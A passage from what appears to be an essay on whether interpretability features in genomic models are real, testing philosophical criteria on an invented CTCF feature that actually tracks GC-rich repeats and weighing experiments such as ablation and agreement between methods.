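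The supposed CTCF feature that actually detects a family of GC-rich repeats is a good test of both philosophers' views. In an invented set of 10,000 candidate sites, the feature is active at all 1,000 copies of the repeat and nowhere else. CTCF binds 300 of these copies and 900 of the other 9,000 sites.

The feature carries information about binding, because CTCF binds 30% of the sites where the feature is active and 10% of the others. It also supports predictions on new chromosomes, since the same repeats occur there. It is therefore a counterexample to the criterion of predictive success. Its predictions would fail in a species whose copies of the repeat had lost the CTCF motif, but a researcher who tested only human DNA would not see this.

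Dennett's approach can measure how bad the label "CTCF binding" is. Listing which 1,000 of the 10,000 sites activate the feature takes about 4,690 bits. Someone who already knows where CTCF binds still needs about 4,500, so the label saves only 4%. Someone who knows where the repeats are needs no further bits. "Repeat family" is by far the better description, even though "CTCF binding" captures a faint but real pattern.

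Under Harding's criteria, the answer depends on the task. In a genomic language model, the feature helps to fill in hidden DNA even at repeats that CTCF doesn't bind, so its activity there isn't an error. It accurately represents repeats and doesn't represent binding. Suppose a sequence-to-function model has the same feature and uses it to predict CTCF signal in K562 cells. At the 700 unbound copies, the feature raises the predicted signal and makes the prediction worse. The model treats these sites as bound when they aren't, so the feature could plausibly be a faulty representation of binding.

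This seems right, because a model that never has to predict binding can't predict it incorrectly. Geneformer's features for genes that are active together are similar, since they are wrong only if someone labels them a "regulatory programme".

The third criterion is disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation doesn't explain anything by itself and so doesn't belong in a test for representation, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* finds the criterion redundant for its own purposes. The possibility of error is still useful in practice. If a researcher defines a feature's concept as whatever activates the feature, the feature can never be wrong and the label is uninformative. Naming the concept "CTCF binding in K562" commits the researcher to counting activations on sequences that CTCF doesn't bind in K562 as mistakes.

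### What evidence could separate the two views?

Experiments can settle part of the dispute between realists and their opponents, such as the choice between one CTCF feature and three. A researcher could remove the motif's shared direction at sites near gene starts, in repeats and in enhancers, and measure how much the log-probability of the correct hidden bases falls. If it falls by 2 in all three settings, the model treats the motif the same way in each, and a single feature predicts everything that three would. If it falls by 2 near gene starts but by 0.5 in repeats, a single feature misses that difference. A realist would say the experiment reveals the model's true concepts and an opponent would say it reveals the more predictive description, but both would choose the same dictionary.

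Convergence between methods is more informative. If networks contain features with definite boundaries, different methods should increasingly agree on those boundaries as the methods improve, but there is no particular reason to expect this if features are only useful descriptions, because different tasks may favour different descriptions. The results so far are mixed. Song and colleagues found good agreement between random starts, while Leask and colleagues found that the boundaries shift with dictionary size.

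Neither agreement nor disagreement between methods would be decisive. Methods could agree because they share an assumption, such as that concepts are sparse directions, just as laboratories can all find the same wrong principal components. If methods kept disagreeing, a realist could reply that nobody had found the right one yet. Agreement between methods with different assumptions would be the best evidence for realism, for example if an SAE trained without labels and a swap-based search using ChIP-seq labels found the same CTCF direction.

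No experiment can separate two explanations that make the same predictions about every input and every intervention. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate using either Lagrangians or Hamiltonians. The two formulations posit different underlying quantities but predict the same results. A realist may believe that at most one of them describes what is really there, but no measurement supports that belief.
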